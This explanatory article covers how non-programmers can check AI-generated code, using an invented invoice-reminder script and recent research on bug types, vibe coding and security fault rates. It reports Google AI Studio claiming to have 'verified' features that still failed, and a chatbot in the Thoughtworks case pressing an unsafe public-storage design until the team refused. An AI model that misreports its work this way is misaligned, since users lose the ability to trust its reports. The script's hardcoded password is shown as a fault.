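# Human Review of AI-Generated Code and Technical Content for Non-Experts

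## What it means to have generated code checked

Human review of AI-generated code means having a competent person examine code written by a language model before anyone relies on it. Software teams were reading each other's code long before language models existed, and for them AI mostly changes how much there is to read. People who cannot program can now describe a task in ordinary language and get back a working program, a data analysis or technical instructions, but they have no good way of judging the result. They face practical questions about whether they need a review, who could do it and how much it would catch, and most of these arise even in a small office task.

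Take an invented clerk in credit control, the part of a business that chases unpaid invoices. The clerk does not program, and types this to a chatbot:

> I have two CSV files from our accounts system. open_items.csv lists everything our customers haven't settled yet, and customers.csv has their email addresses. Write me a Python script that finds the invoices more than 30 days overdue and emails the customer a reminder for each one.

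Under the request the clerk pastes the column headings of both files. On 1 December 2026 the first file holds four lines:

| Account no | Customer name | Type | Document no | Due date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1108 | Delta Print | Invoice | 7690 | 25/09/2026 | 1250.00 |
| 1042 | Marsh & Sons | Invoice | 7731 | 09/10/2026 | 480.00 |
| 1042 | Marsh & Sons | Credit note | 7802 | 09/10/2026 | -480.00 |
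| 1215 | Delta Print | Invoice | 7918 | 10/12/2026 | 300.00 |

The customer file has one line per account, with the account number, the customer's name and an email address. The chatbot replies with a script, and the clerk types the mailbox's address and password into the two gaps it has left for them:

```python
import smtplib
import pandas as pd
from email.message import EmailMessage

SENDER = "credit.control@example.com"
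PASSWORD = "Tulip-4471"

items = pd.read_csv("open_items.csv")
customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")

items["Due date"] = pd.to_datetime(items["Due date"], format="%m/%d/%Y", errors="coerce")
cutoff = pd.Timestamp.today().normalize() - pd.Timedelta(days=30)
overdue = items[(items["Type"] == "Invoice") & (items["Due date"] < cutoff)]
overdue = overdue.merge(customers, on="Customer name")

with smtplib.SMTP("smtp.example.com", 587) as server:
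    server.starttls()
    server.login(SENDER, PASSWORD)
    for _, row in overdue.iterrows():
        msg = EmailMessage()
        msg["From"] = SENDER
        msg["To"] = row["Email"]
        msg["Subject"] = f"Overdue invoice {row['Document no']}"
        msg.set_content(f"Invoice {row['Document no']} for £{row['Amount']:.2f} was due on "
                        f"{row['Due date']:%d %B %Y}. Please arrange payment.")
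        server.send_message(msg)

print(f"{len(overdue)} reminders sent.")
```

The first three lines load two ready-made email tools and pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables. The next two hold the login for the mailbox. The script then reads both files and converts the due dates from text into dates that Python can compare. According to the pandas documentation, the settings on that line leave a blank wherever an entry does not fit the stated pattern. The script calculates the date 30 days ago, keeps the invoices due before then, and looks up each customer's email address in the second file. The indented block logs in to the mail server and writes and sends one message per invoice. The last line reports the count.

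The clerk runs it. A few seconds later the screen shows "3 reminders sent." and no error message. The script has five faults.

### Why code that runs can still be wrong

Python stops with an error message when a program breaks the grammar of the language, or when it reaches an instruction it can't carry out, such as opening a file that doesn't exist. It doesn't check whether the program does what the clerk wanted, so a program that emails the wrong person can run without an error.

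The current version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) covers 126 studies, the latest from June 2026, and sorts the bugs they report into six categories. Functional bugs, where the code produces the wrong output or implements the wrong feature, appear in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs, a broad group that includes crashes, slowness and code that is hard to maintain, appear in 59%. Syntax bugs, which break the grammar of the programming language, appear in 48%. Fewer than 30% of the studies report system bugs, which involve such things as memory, files and databases. Bugs in test code appear in 9%, and a small remainder of bugs is described too vaguely to classify.

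Those percentages count studies that mention a type of bug, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to look for, and they don't show how many bugs a given script will contain. Models from OpenAI's GPT family feature in 85% of the studies, and many of the versions tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old. The review is a good guide to the kinds of fault that occur, but it doesn't reliably show how often they occur now.

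For someone who only wants to use the code, it helps to regroup the faults by what they do to the user. Syntax bugs then mostly drop out, because they prevent the program from running, and the clerk can paste the error message back into the chat. Five kinds are left:

- The code does the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues cite a model that turned a lease agreement into a smart contract, a program that handles payments on a blockchain. The lease gave its sums in US dollars and the program treated them as Ether, a cryptocurrency.
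- The code leaves something out. One example in the review is a short Java routine for swapping two entries in a list. It works until someone asks for a position beyond the end of the list, a case for which it makes no provision.
- The code exposes data or access. It might put customer records where strangers can read them, or give an outsider a way into a system. Gao and colleagues excluded studies that deal mainly with security, because other reviews cover them, so their figures are no guide to this kind of fault, which is common.
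- The code depends on packages that are unsuitable or do not exist. A package is ready-made code that other people publish, as pandas is. Models sometimes invent one. An invented package usually fails with an error message, whereas a real but unsuitable one may install and run without complaint.
- Nobody can maintain the code. It works today, but the next person cannot follow it or change it safely. In the review this is the most common form of stability bug. A mild case is a function that asks for a maximum size and then never uses it, which leaves a later reader wondering whether the author forgot something.

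In the clerk's script, two of the faults make it do the wrong thing, two are omissions and one exposes access.

Invented packages are a form of hallucination, in which a model produces plausible content that has no basis. It is unclear how many bugs hallucination explains. The review's summary attributes a substantial proportion of the common bugs to it, but according to the body of the text, only a few of the studies explicitly identified it as a cause. Gao and colleagues treat it as one possible origin of several kinds of bug, which seems the safer reading. The origin matters little to the clerk anyway, since a reminder is just as wrong if the model merely misread the request.

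Programmers usually guard against silent faults by writing tests, which run the code on an input whose right answer is already known and compare the results. Chatbots will also write tests and may report that the code passes them, but this helps only to the extent that the tests are right. A model that misinterprets the request may well build the same mistake into the test. Gao and colleagues relay criticism that HumanEval, a set of Python exercises that researchers have used heavily to grade models, contains incorrect test cases and even wrong reference solutions. They also pass on the term "silent horror" for a bug in code that passes its tests but is still wrong.

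### What a review is for

Human-in-the-loop review is a process in which a person must examine a model's output before anyone uses it. A process that lets people skip this step does not qualify, even if someone is available to do the review.

Two roles recur in any such process. The requester asked the model for the code and wants to use it. A qualified reviewer has the knowledge to find the faults that matter in this particular piece of work, and the time and authority to reject it. A good Python programmer with five minutes to spare and no power to stop the script does not qualify. A subject-matter expert knows the field the work is about. The clerk's script requires knowledge of both Python and credit control, and the clerk is the expert in credit control. A review of this script is therefore best thought of as joint work, with the programmer and the clerk each supplying knowledge the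 other lacks. A programmer who reads the code without talking to the clerk would lack the knowledge of credit control needed to review it.

People ask for a review for three different purposes, and often do not say which they have in mind.

One purpose of checking generated code is to find faults. The reviewer reads the code, runs it on inputs likely to cause problems, and looks for places where it will break, leak data or give a wrong answer. Much of this work needs technical skill, and most research on code review measures how well people find faults.

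Checking can also mean confirming that the code does what the requester wanted, and a script with no technical errors can still fail this check. The clerk asked for invoices "more than 30 days overdue". Only someone who knows the firm can say whether it starts chasing payment 30 days after the due date or 30 days after the invoice date, and a programmer's guess is no better than the model's.

The remaining purpose is to establish who is responsible. Somebody decides that the script may run, and everybody knows who that was. This is useful even when the reviewer finds nothing, because if a customer complains, someone can answer for the script and switch it off. It is also the easiest purpose to fake, since a reviewer can sign in a second without spending an hour reading the script.

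Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. When a colleague glances at the script and says "looks fine to me", the clerk may take that to cover all three, though the colleague probably meant only that nothing in the Python looked odd.

### Vibe coding and pull requests

The clerk was "vibe coding", a term that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in February 2025 and that people have used loosely since. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 academic and practitioner sources and defines the term at two levels. At the minimum, a person states what they want mainly in natural language, and a model writes the code and revises it in response to further messages. The stricter form, which is closer to Karpathy's original, adds that the person reads little or none of the code line by line and accepts or rejects it mainly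 by how it behaves. Here the term has the stricter sense of making software by prompting a model and judging the result by running it, without reading the code.

The person describes a goal, the model generates code, the person runs it and reports any visible problems, and the cycle repeats. This process is quite good at removing faults the person can see, but it does nothing about the rest, so a script may still contain all of its hidden faults after several rounds.

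*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) examines how people check such code, using 518 accounts of vibe coding drawn from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Many of the people described skipped testing, used the output unchanged, or asked the AI tool to do the checking. The accounts don't show how AI users in general behave, because the selection rules excluded experienced developers who kept up their usual checks. Some people built a product and then could not repair it when it broke. A professional who vibe codes has chosen not to read the code and can change their mind, an option the clerk doesn't have.

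Unlike the clerk, professional teams have pull requests, which are proposals to change shared code that other people examine before the changes join the main version. Reviewers see which lines the author wants to add or remove. They can comment on particular lines, ask for changes, and approve or reject the whole proposal, and the discussion stays on record. Teams can also block anyone from merging a change without an approval, which is one way to help enforce the "must".

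A pull request creates a pause for review before code is used, although a careless reviewer can still approve it. The clerk's script has no such pause. The chatbot's code sits in a folder on an office computer, and one double-click is enough to send emails to customers.

### Which errors remain, and who would notice

Stronger models may reduce the problem, but they probably won't solve it. By late 2026 the strongest coding models can work as agents, running commands and editing files on their own, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A 25-line script is well within their range, and a leading model might avoid several of the five faults above and might ask the clerk a question or two before writing anything.

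Gao and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models for programming. The respondents found syntax errors and other low-level slips the easiest to fix. They had trouble diagnosing bugs that came from misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and unusual cases that the code overlooked. As models improve, they seem likely to stop making the easy errors first, though the survey cannot show this. If they do, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of the kind that even these experienced users found hard to diagnose.

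Some of those faults also come from missing information, which better coding skill would not fix. The clerk sent the chatbot two sets of column headings. An agent with access to the files could have learned much more, and a cautious one could have asked. But a correct script depends partly on knowing how this firm deals with its customers, which may not be written down anywhere.

The useful question about generated code is what could still be wrong with it and who would find out. If the script crashes, the clerk will know within seconds. If it sends a reminder it shouldn't have, the customer will probably notice first. If it fails to send one, the mistake may go unnoticed for months, until someone asks why an invoice is still unpaid. And if it has exposed access to a company system, the firm may see no sign of this until an outsider has used that access.

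## What a non-programmer can and cannot check alone

No one else is available to read the clerk's script, so the clerk has to check it first. Someone who can't read Python can still read a plain-language description of the code, or run the code and check the output. Reading the description takes less effort, and chatbots usually provide one without being asked, but it seems to help people less than they might expect.

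A few years ago, the harder problem was getting working code at all. In *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, Feldman and Anderson (2024) gave 67 students with no programming experience four small Python tasks each. The students saw examples of inputs and outputs and described the task in words, and Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote the code. They solved 1.4 of the four tasks on average. One student submitted 90 prompts and solved two. Current models can handle much vaguer requests, so that result is out of date. The study also didn't measure how well students could check code, because the researchers' own tests showed them whether each program was right, and the clerk has no such tests.

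### Reading a plain-language explanation

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied the step that Feldman and Anderson had done for their students. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had never worked in programming or data science. Each person judged eight analyses of the same table, which held 27 weeks of figures for a fictional television company. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, wrote and ran code for each task, then explained its methods and results. Participants saw the explanation but not the code.

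The researchers did a lot to make people suspicious. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay. Everyone had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. Virk and Liu also corrected by hand any explanations that did not describe the code faithfully, which nobody does for chatbot users.

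Even so, the group did not detect any flaw consistently. Many flaws were found by only one person, and some that could have led to a bad business decision were found by no one. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the model tried only $1,000. A reader can notice this without knowing statistics by comparing the answer with the question, and 5 of the 10 participants did. In another task, the model tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most of these marketing people did not flag the omission. In general, they were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. Some of their objections were mistaken.

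Virk and Liu suspected that the model's decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs of text, and that people accepted them because they couldn't think of other options. In a second survey, they showed 18 people in similar jobs new answers from the model, with each step set out separately. For half of the tasks, each person also saw two alternatives to every step. The pricing flaw was found by 8 of the 9 people who saw only the steps and 4 of the 9 who also saw alternatives. Separating the steps made little difference to how often people found the other flaws, and on four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most.

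Chance could produce differences of this size in groups of nine or ten, so the results don't establish that alternatives do harm. The model's age is a weaker reason for caution. A current model would probably have tried the whole price range, but the study tested people, and a better model doesn't make them better at noticing that an answer covers only one price in a range. A stronger reason is that the company was imaginary. Virk and Liu accept that people might catch more in their usual work, and the clerk does know these customers. The participants also could only read, with nothing to run or try out.

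Many bugs in AI-generated code are visible in an ordinary-language description of the program, if the description is good enough. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, collected about 200 bugs from each of two recent models and translated the faulty programs into detailed ordinary language, mostly by fixed rules. Experienced programmers judged that a reader could recognise, from the description alone, 169 of the 203 bugs from Claude Opus 4.7 and 156 of the 191 from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Recognising the others mostly required knowledge of Python, such as how a particular library behaves. Nearly half of the recognisable bugs arose where the request left something open and the model made a plausible guess.

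That is an upper limit, and a chatbot's summary will usually fall well below it, because a summary can omit the detail that is wrong. For example, "Converts the due dates" is a fair summary of one line in the clerk's script, but it hides the fault. "Reads the due dates as month, day, year" would reveal it.

### Knowing the risk and acting on it

Non-developers report checking AI-generated code less often than professionals do, and ignorance of the risk doesn't seem to be the main reason. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers, 54 novices with some training and 54 professionals. The groups gave similar answers to six statements about quality, such as that AI-generated code looks correct but hides deeper problems. They differed on how often they check the code before using it. About 45% of the professionals chose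 "always", and about 45% of the novices chose "often". Non-developers' answers were spread more evenly over the lower frequencies, and only non-developers chose "never".

The gap is narrower than those figures suggest. The survey found no clear difference between the groups in running code unchecked, testing it carefully, or trusting code they don't fully understand. But when something broke, non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Once the researchers controlled for coding habits, group membership no longer predicted how often someone checked, but time spent coding without AI did. All of this is self-reported, and a professional may use "checking" to mean reading the code, while a non-developer may mean looking at what appears on the screen.

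Even people who write code for a living often check it only by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey that asked scientists who program for accounts of actual episodes. Of these accounts, 52.8% described running the generated code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The clerk can also run code, and can learn more from doing so than whether the code produces errors.

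### Checks that need no programming

It helps to write down the right answer first. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, had three AI coding systems build the same four web apps, adding and changing features in stages. They compared every version with expectations that they had written before generating any code. They found 23 failures in apps that appeared to work, and sorted them into five kinds:

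- What the screen shows is disconnected from the data behind it. Clicking a thumbnail in an image gallery opened a different picture.
- A later change removes an earlier rule. After a redesign, users of a task board could move a task straight from "not started" to "finished", which the original rules forbade.
- A visible feature has nothing behind it. One board invited users to drop cards in an archive area, and dropping them there did nothing.
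- A change breaks something that used to work. Cards stopped showing their status when the board became a whiteboard.
- The app does not save data properly. A gallery stored favourites by position, so different pictures were favourites after the page reloaded.

Nobody needs to read code to notice these. Someone has to know what should happen, and then click, reload and look.

FlowCheck is a tool for stating such expectations by pointing at parts of an app, for example that applying a promotional code must change the total. It then analyses the code to see whether the connection exists. It caught all 30 faults that the researchers planted, with no false alarms, while the best of three language models found 26. The comparison somewhat favours FlowCheck, because each planted fault broke an expectation already entered into it, while the models had at most a list of features and some general advice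 on unusual cases. Only 11 of the 23 original failures fit its method completely. Vir and colleagues have not yet tested FlowCheck with users, though they plan to, so there is no evidence on whether non-programmers could use it to state the right expectations.

The clerk can borrow the idea without the tool.

**A case with a known answer.** On 1 December the clerk could have checked the four lines by hand. Only invoice 7690 needs a reminder, since 7918 isn't due until 10 December and a credit note cancels 7731. The script reported three reminders instead of one, which is reason enough to stop using it, even without knowing the cause.

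A made-up case can help find the cause. Suppose someone runs the same script on 20 April 2026, on a file with a single invoice due on 3 April. The invoice is 17 days late, so no reminder should go out. The file gives the due date as 03/04/2026, but the script reads dates in the American order, month first, so it treats the invoice as due on 4 March and 47 days late. It sends a reminder that gives the due date as 04 March 2026, which the clerk would recognise as wrong.

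A badly chosen case can pass by luck. Here are five that the clerk might try on the same day:

| Date in the file | Days late | Right result | How the script reads it | Script's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026 | 17 | No reminder | 4 March | Reminder |
| 04/04/2026 | 16 | No reminder | 4 April | No reminder |
| 03/02/2026 | 76 | Reminder | 2 March | Reminder |
| 05/03/2026 | 46 | Reminder | 3 May | No reminder |
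| 13/03/2026 | 38 | Reminder | No date at all | No reminder |

The second and third cases come out right despite the fault. The clerk can't know in advance which dates will reveal it, so it is worth trying several, some a little under the 30-day limit and some a little over. In the last case, because there is no thirteenth month, the script leaves the date blank and omits the invoice without a message. The same thing happened in December to invoice 7690, the only one that needed chasing.

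**Counting rows in and out.** The requester should be able to account for every line that goes into a program. For the clerk, each invoice should either produce one reminder or have a reason not to. Totals alone can mislead. The December file contains three invoices and the script sent three reminders, but the totals match only by coincidence. Ticking off the invoice numbers shows that 7690 is missing and 7918 appears twice, for a reason unrelated to dates.

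**Extreme inputs.** *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an app for managing school trips. One author, a primary-school teacher with no software background, generated it with some help from the other, a computer engineer. The app's calendar control blocked birth dates before 2013, but the form accepted any date typed by hand, including future dates. The app also let the pair move a school trip to the year 1. The clerk could try a blank due date, an invoice due in 2062, a customer missing from the customer file, and a file with no invoices. Before each test, the clerk should decide what ought to happen.

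To keep these experiments from reaching customers, the clerk can copy the whole folder, replace every address in the copied customer file with the clerk's own, and run the copied script. A plain text editor is safer for this than a spreadsheet, which may rewrite the dates when it saves. The clerk can then read each message as a customer would. Copying protects only what is in the folder, so a script that also changed records in the accounts system would still change the real ones. This script doesn't, but the clerk can't confirm that from the code.

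Thorough checking of this kind can take a long time. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, a follow-up on the school-trips app, Mancas and Mancas (2026) report more than 56 hours of testing and debugging, with the teacher doing about 80% of the work. They call the result bug-free, but testing can't establish that, and they had only stopped finding faults that mattered to them. A 25-line script takes far less time to test, but testing can't prove that it is bug-free either.

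### Faults that these checks leave hidden

A self-check compares the output with what the requester expected, so it misses any fault that doesn't affect the output. The clerk's reminders could all be correct even if the mailbox password was stored in the file where anyone could read it.

The school-trips app had a fault that was nearly as well hidden. Without being asked, Google AI Studio had set the database to delete all dependent records whenever a user deleted the record above them. Deleting one county could therefore also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, hundreds of rows in seven other tables. The engineer found this while examining the database code. The teacher might have found it by deleting a county and then looking through the other tables, but would have had to think of trying that.

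Self-checks also repeat the requester's mistakes. If the clerk has the firm's 30-day rule wrong and described it that way to the chatbot, the script will match the answers the clerk worked out by hand, and both will be wrong. Correct results today don't guarantee correct results next year, since an update to the accounts system might change the layout of the exported file. Running the script also won't show whether someone else could safely change it.

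### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

A chatbot asked whether its own script is right can repeat the original mistake in its answer, just as it can in the tests it writes. If the script wrongly treats the dates as American, the chatbot's explanation may well do the same. A second model might not make that mistake, but it can make others.

After each round, Google AI Studio reported that it had implemented and "verified" everything Mancas and Mancas asked for. After the first such report, the form still accepted impossible birth dates, and Microsoft Access could not open the backup files. Asking the model to confirm its answer may not help. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) includes a case in which a model attributed a Java bug to an "and" that should have been an "or", when the real cause was a missing check for an empty list. When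 asked again, the model repeated its explanation and confirmed that it applied.

Most AI statements about code are true, which makes the false ones harder to catch. *Between the Commits* (2026), an analysis of long coding sessions with AI, found errors in about 1 in 18 of the factual statements it could check. Since a reply usually contains several statements and suggestions, roughly one in four or five replies had an error.

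Programmers also have trouble spotting incorrect assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when it runs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers assertions that a model had written. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases.

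The explanation still gives the clerk things to test. The clerk can ask the model whether the script reads the day or the month first, and what it does with a date it can't read. If the model's answer is that the day comes first, a test invoice due on 3 April will show that it doesn't.

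## Deciding when a qualified reviewer is needed

Even if the chatbot corrects the script and every case the clerk works out by hand now comes out right, the script may still contain faults that such checks can't detect. Whether to have someone qualified look for them depends largely on how much harm they could do. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) advises organisations to increase review, testing and approval as the risk rises. Its low-risk example is a prototype or internal tool that uses no sensitive data, and its high-risk example is a login tool that handles secrets or personal information. The clerk's script, like many office scripts, is somewhere in between.

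### Questions that decide it

A requester can answer most of these without reading code:

- What can the code change or delete? A script that only reads a file and prints a list can mislead people, but it can't destroy anything. The clerk's script leaves the accounts alone but sends emails in the firm's name.
- Can anyone undo it? A backup may restore a deleted file. Nobody can take back an email that a customer has read.
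- Whose data does it use? The clerk's script handles customers' names, email addresses and debts, and the password to a company mailbox.
- Who can reach it? Only people with access to the clerk's folder can open the script, whereas anyone on the internet can try to break into a public web page.
- How many people rely on it? If five branches have copies of a faulty script, someone has to find and replace all five.
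- How long will it run? The clerk can check the whole result of a script that runs once. A weekly script meets new data every week, and repeats any fault it has.
- Could the requester notice a wrong result? The clerk could easily miss a reminder that the script never sent.

The clerk has to answer the first question partly on trust. A script normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so this one could delete any file the clerk can delete, even if the clerk never asked for that. Similarly, the teacher who built the school-trips app never asked for a database in which deleting a county also deleted its schools. A requester who doesn't know the answer to a question is safer assuming the worse one.

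Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because a script that wipes the only copy of a customer list is dangerous even if one person uses it only once.

### Four levels of review

The answers sort code roughly into four levels. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and an organisation could reasonably draw them elsewhere.

| Level | What the code is like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check only | A mistake would do little harm, and the requester would probably notice it | A script that adds up last year's invoices by month, from a copy of the file, for the clerk's own use |
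| A competent colleague | Other people use the result, but a mistake costs little and is easy to correct | A script that combines three branches' sales figures for a weekly meeting |
| A qualified reviewer | The code acts on customers or shared records, handles private data or passwords, or could do real damage unnoticed | The invoice script |
| Specialist security or legal review | Strangers can reach the code, it moves money, or it affects people's legal rights | A website where customers log in to see and pay their invoices |

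A competent colleague is someone who knows the data, or some Python, and can spare half an hour. That person might notice that one branch's sales have doubled overnight, but probably wouldn't find a security flaw.

The invoice script needs a qualified reviewer because it sends messages that nobody can take back, contains a password, and can leave out an invoice without anyone noticing. The reviewer doesn't need to be a security specialist as long as the script stays on one office computer and only the clerk runs it.

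Some changes to the script would call for a higher level of review. If customers could see what they owe on a web page, a security specialist should review the page. If the reminders began to include interest or threats of court action, someone with legal knowledge should check the sums and the wording. Running the script automatically every night would make the existing review more important, because the clerk would no longer be there to see the results, but it wouldn't necessarily require a specialist.

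The clerk can also lower the level of review the script needs by having it do less. Suppose the script only listed overdue invoices, and the clerk checked the list and sent the reminders by hand. The script would no longer need the mailbox password and could not send anything to the wrong customer. It might still miss invoices, but the clerk could check for this by comparing the list with the accounts system. A competent colleague would then be enough to review the script. This change may cost less than a review, and the clerk can ask the chatbot to make it.

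The level can also change when the code gains more users. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes an example from its own marketing department in *The VibeSec reckoning*. A colleague without a technical background had used AI tools to build a prototype for assembling videos, and a specialist team had to make it usable for the company's 10,000 employees. The AI recommended making the file storage public, and when the team objected, it replied that every company does this. It offered a safer design only after the team firmly refused. The team also found that an account the software used had permission to create access passes for databases it didn't need. Either mistake might have mattered little in a demonstration with dummy files, but in a tool for the whole company, the public storage could have exposed unreleased material and audience data.

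### Weighing the cost of a review

For code near a boundary, it can help to estimate whether a review would pay for itself. It does when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the code still has a serious fault after the requester's own checks, and d is the chance that the reviewer finds it. L is the loss if nobody finds it, and C is the cost of the review, including any cost of delay.

As an invented example, suppose that p is 10%, d is 50% and C is £160, the price of two hours of a programmer's time at £80 an hour. Of 100 scripts like this one, ten would have a serious fault, and reviewers would find five of them. The 100 reviews would cost £16,000, so each discovery would have to prevent a loss of at least £3,200 on average to cover that cost. The formula gives the same break-even point for a single script: £160 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = £3,200.

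The clerk's script could plausibly lose the firm that much. The original version omitted Delta Print's overdue invoice for £1,250, and failing to collect three invoices of that size would cost the firm £3,750.

The formula counts only the faults that a review finds, so it somewhat undervalues a good review, which can also settle what the firm means by "30 days overdue" and make someone responsible for the script. A bigger problem is that nobody knows the value of p.

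### What is known about the fault rate

Most of the measurements cover only security weaknesses, and many come from tasks that researchers chose because they were likely to produce insecure code. Such tasks are useful for comparing models, but they are weaker evidence of how often ordinary code is insecure.

Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 selected coding tasks. The resulting code contained a vulnerability in 45% of cases, a widely quoted figure. The tasks offered a choice between a secure and an insecure method, so the result doesn't mean that 45% of all generated code is insecure. Veracode also sells products that find vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in a high number.

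The figure is more than a year old, but newer models have not clearly improved on it. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote secure code 68% of the time, and six of the 11 did so only 50% to 53% of the time. The average across all the models Veracode has tested is 56%, against 55% in its first report. The results for the 11 new models are more informative, because an average that includes old models tends to move slowly.

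A test closer to the clerk's situation gave broadly similar results. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 requests for Python code. The requests covered nine common weaknesses, including a password written into the code, as in the clerk's script. Two automated scanners found nothing wrong with 54% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8, the best model by this measure, and 31% of those from Haiku 4.5, the worst. Scanners can flag trivial problems, so the remaining drafts were not all dangerous.

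Scanners can also miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an earlier test of code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A scanner found the weakness that the researchers were looking for in about 18% of the samples, but people who inspected the code found it in about 74%. A fault rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the faults were found.

Coding agents are more capable than the models in that earlier test, and the code they write usually works, but it often isn't secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading agents on 450 tasks. They completed most of the tasks, but few of their solutions were secure. Their code was almost never secure when security depended on a policy that the request didn't state. This is worrying for non-programmers, who are unlikely to know which policies to state. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a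 review of research on generated code, describes another benchmark in which real attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly.

Agents are also more likely to write insecure code when the existing code around them is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes experiments that gave agents the same task with either secure or insecure code nearby. The agents tended to copy the weaknesses they found, and careful instructions reduced the copying but did not prevent it. An agent working in an office folder full of old scripts that contain passwords might well put a password in the next script it writes.

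Ordinary code seems to do better than these tests suggest. Surikov cites an analysis that reported at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools. People may have corrected some of that code before publishing it, and the figure excludes any weaknesses the detection tools missed.

Code written by people has faults too. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples from human programmers and three older models. In Python, fewer of the models' samples had general defects, but more had security vulnerabilities. That comparison matters to a firm choosing between AI and a programmer. The clerk would probably otherwise chase the invoices by hand, so the relevant comparison is with the clerk's own mistakes.

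None of these studies measures how often a model misunderstands an office worker's request, which caused several of the clerk's faults. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks*, Mackenzie Jackson of the security company Aikido expects better tools to reduce many of the risks in AI-generated code, but thinks flaws in business logic, such as unsafe assumptions about unusual cases, will be harder to fix.

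On this evidence, 10% is a reasonable guess for a script that handles a password and customer data, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. With the same invented values for d and C, the break-even loss is £640 if p is 50% and £16,000 if p is 2%.

The decision often doesn't depend on the exact value of p. If a fault could cost £50,000, the review pays for itself as long as p is above 0.64%. If a fault could cost at most £300, the review doesn't pay for itself even if a serious fault is certain, because the reviewer has only a 50% chance of finding it. The value of p matters mainly for losses between these two amounts, where it makes sense to lean towards a review if the code handles logins or private data.

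### Losses that the formula handles badly

The formula uses averages, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being present and would cost the firm £1 million. With d still at 50%, a review prevents an average loss of £50, which is less than its £160 price. But a small firm might not survive losing £1 million, so it may sensibly pay more than the average loss prevented to avoid ruin, as people do when they buy insurance. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small chance, either. If it is really 1 in 1,000, the review prevents an average loss of £500, which is more than its price.

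People outside the organisation may also bear the loss. Anyone who obtained the mailbox password could write to customers from the firm's real address and ask them to pay into a new bank account. Some customers might lose thousands of pounds, while the firm might lose little more than some goodwill. If L includes only the firm's own losses, the firm will review too little, so L should include the customers' losses as well. Even then, the calculation leaves out the fact that the customers never agreed to take the risk. The law may also require the firm to protect customers' data, whatever the result of the calculation.

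For these cases, the levels are a better guide than the formula. A website that handles payments needs review by a specialist even if someone can produce a calculation in which the review costs more than it saves.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees serious risks in AI-generated code but also expects large benefits. It set out this view in *Vibe check*, a blog post published on 24 March 2026 that is mainly about whether organisations will start to build software that they now rent.

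Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief* reports that the post describes vibe coding as an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* gives some of the reasons: people with little or no technical experience often produce code that is unreliable, hard to maintain or critically flawed, and experienced programmers tend to find AI output well below the standard they need.

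Some of the expected benefits are commercial. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports the agency's view that AI is making it faster and cheaper for organisations to build software that meets their needs well enough, though the agency expects any large shift away from rented software to take several years. The clerk's script is a small example, since the firm could have bought a product that sends reminders.

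The agency also sees possible gains in security. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech on the same day that software written by hand is "consistently vulnerable", and that disrupting this is a huge opportunity. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Dave Chismon, who wrote the post, thinks AI-generated code could one day be more tightly restricted than the best commercial products are now. AI could also strengthen old systems that an organisation can't easily replace. The clerk can't count on having any of the safeguards Chismon proposes, which include models that write secure code by default, AI review of all code, and fixed technical limits on what code may do.

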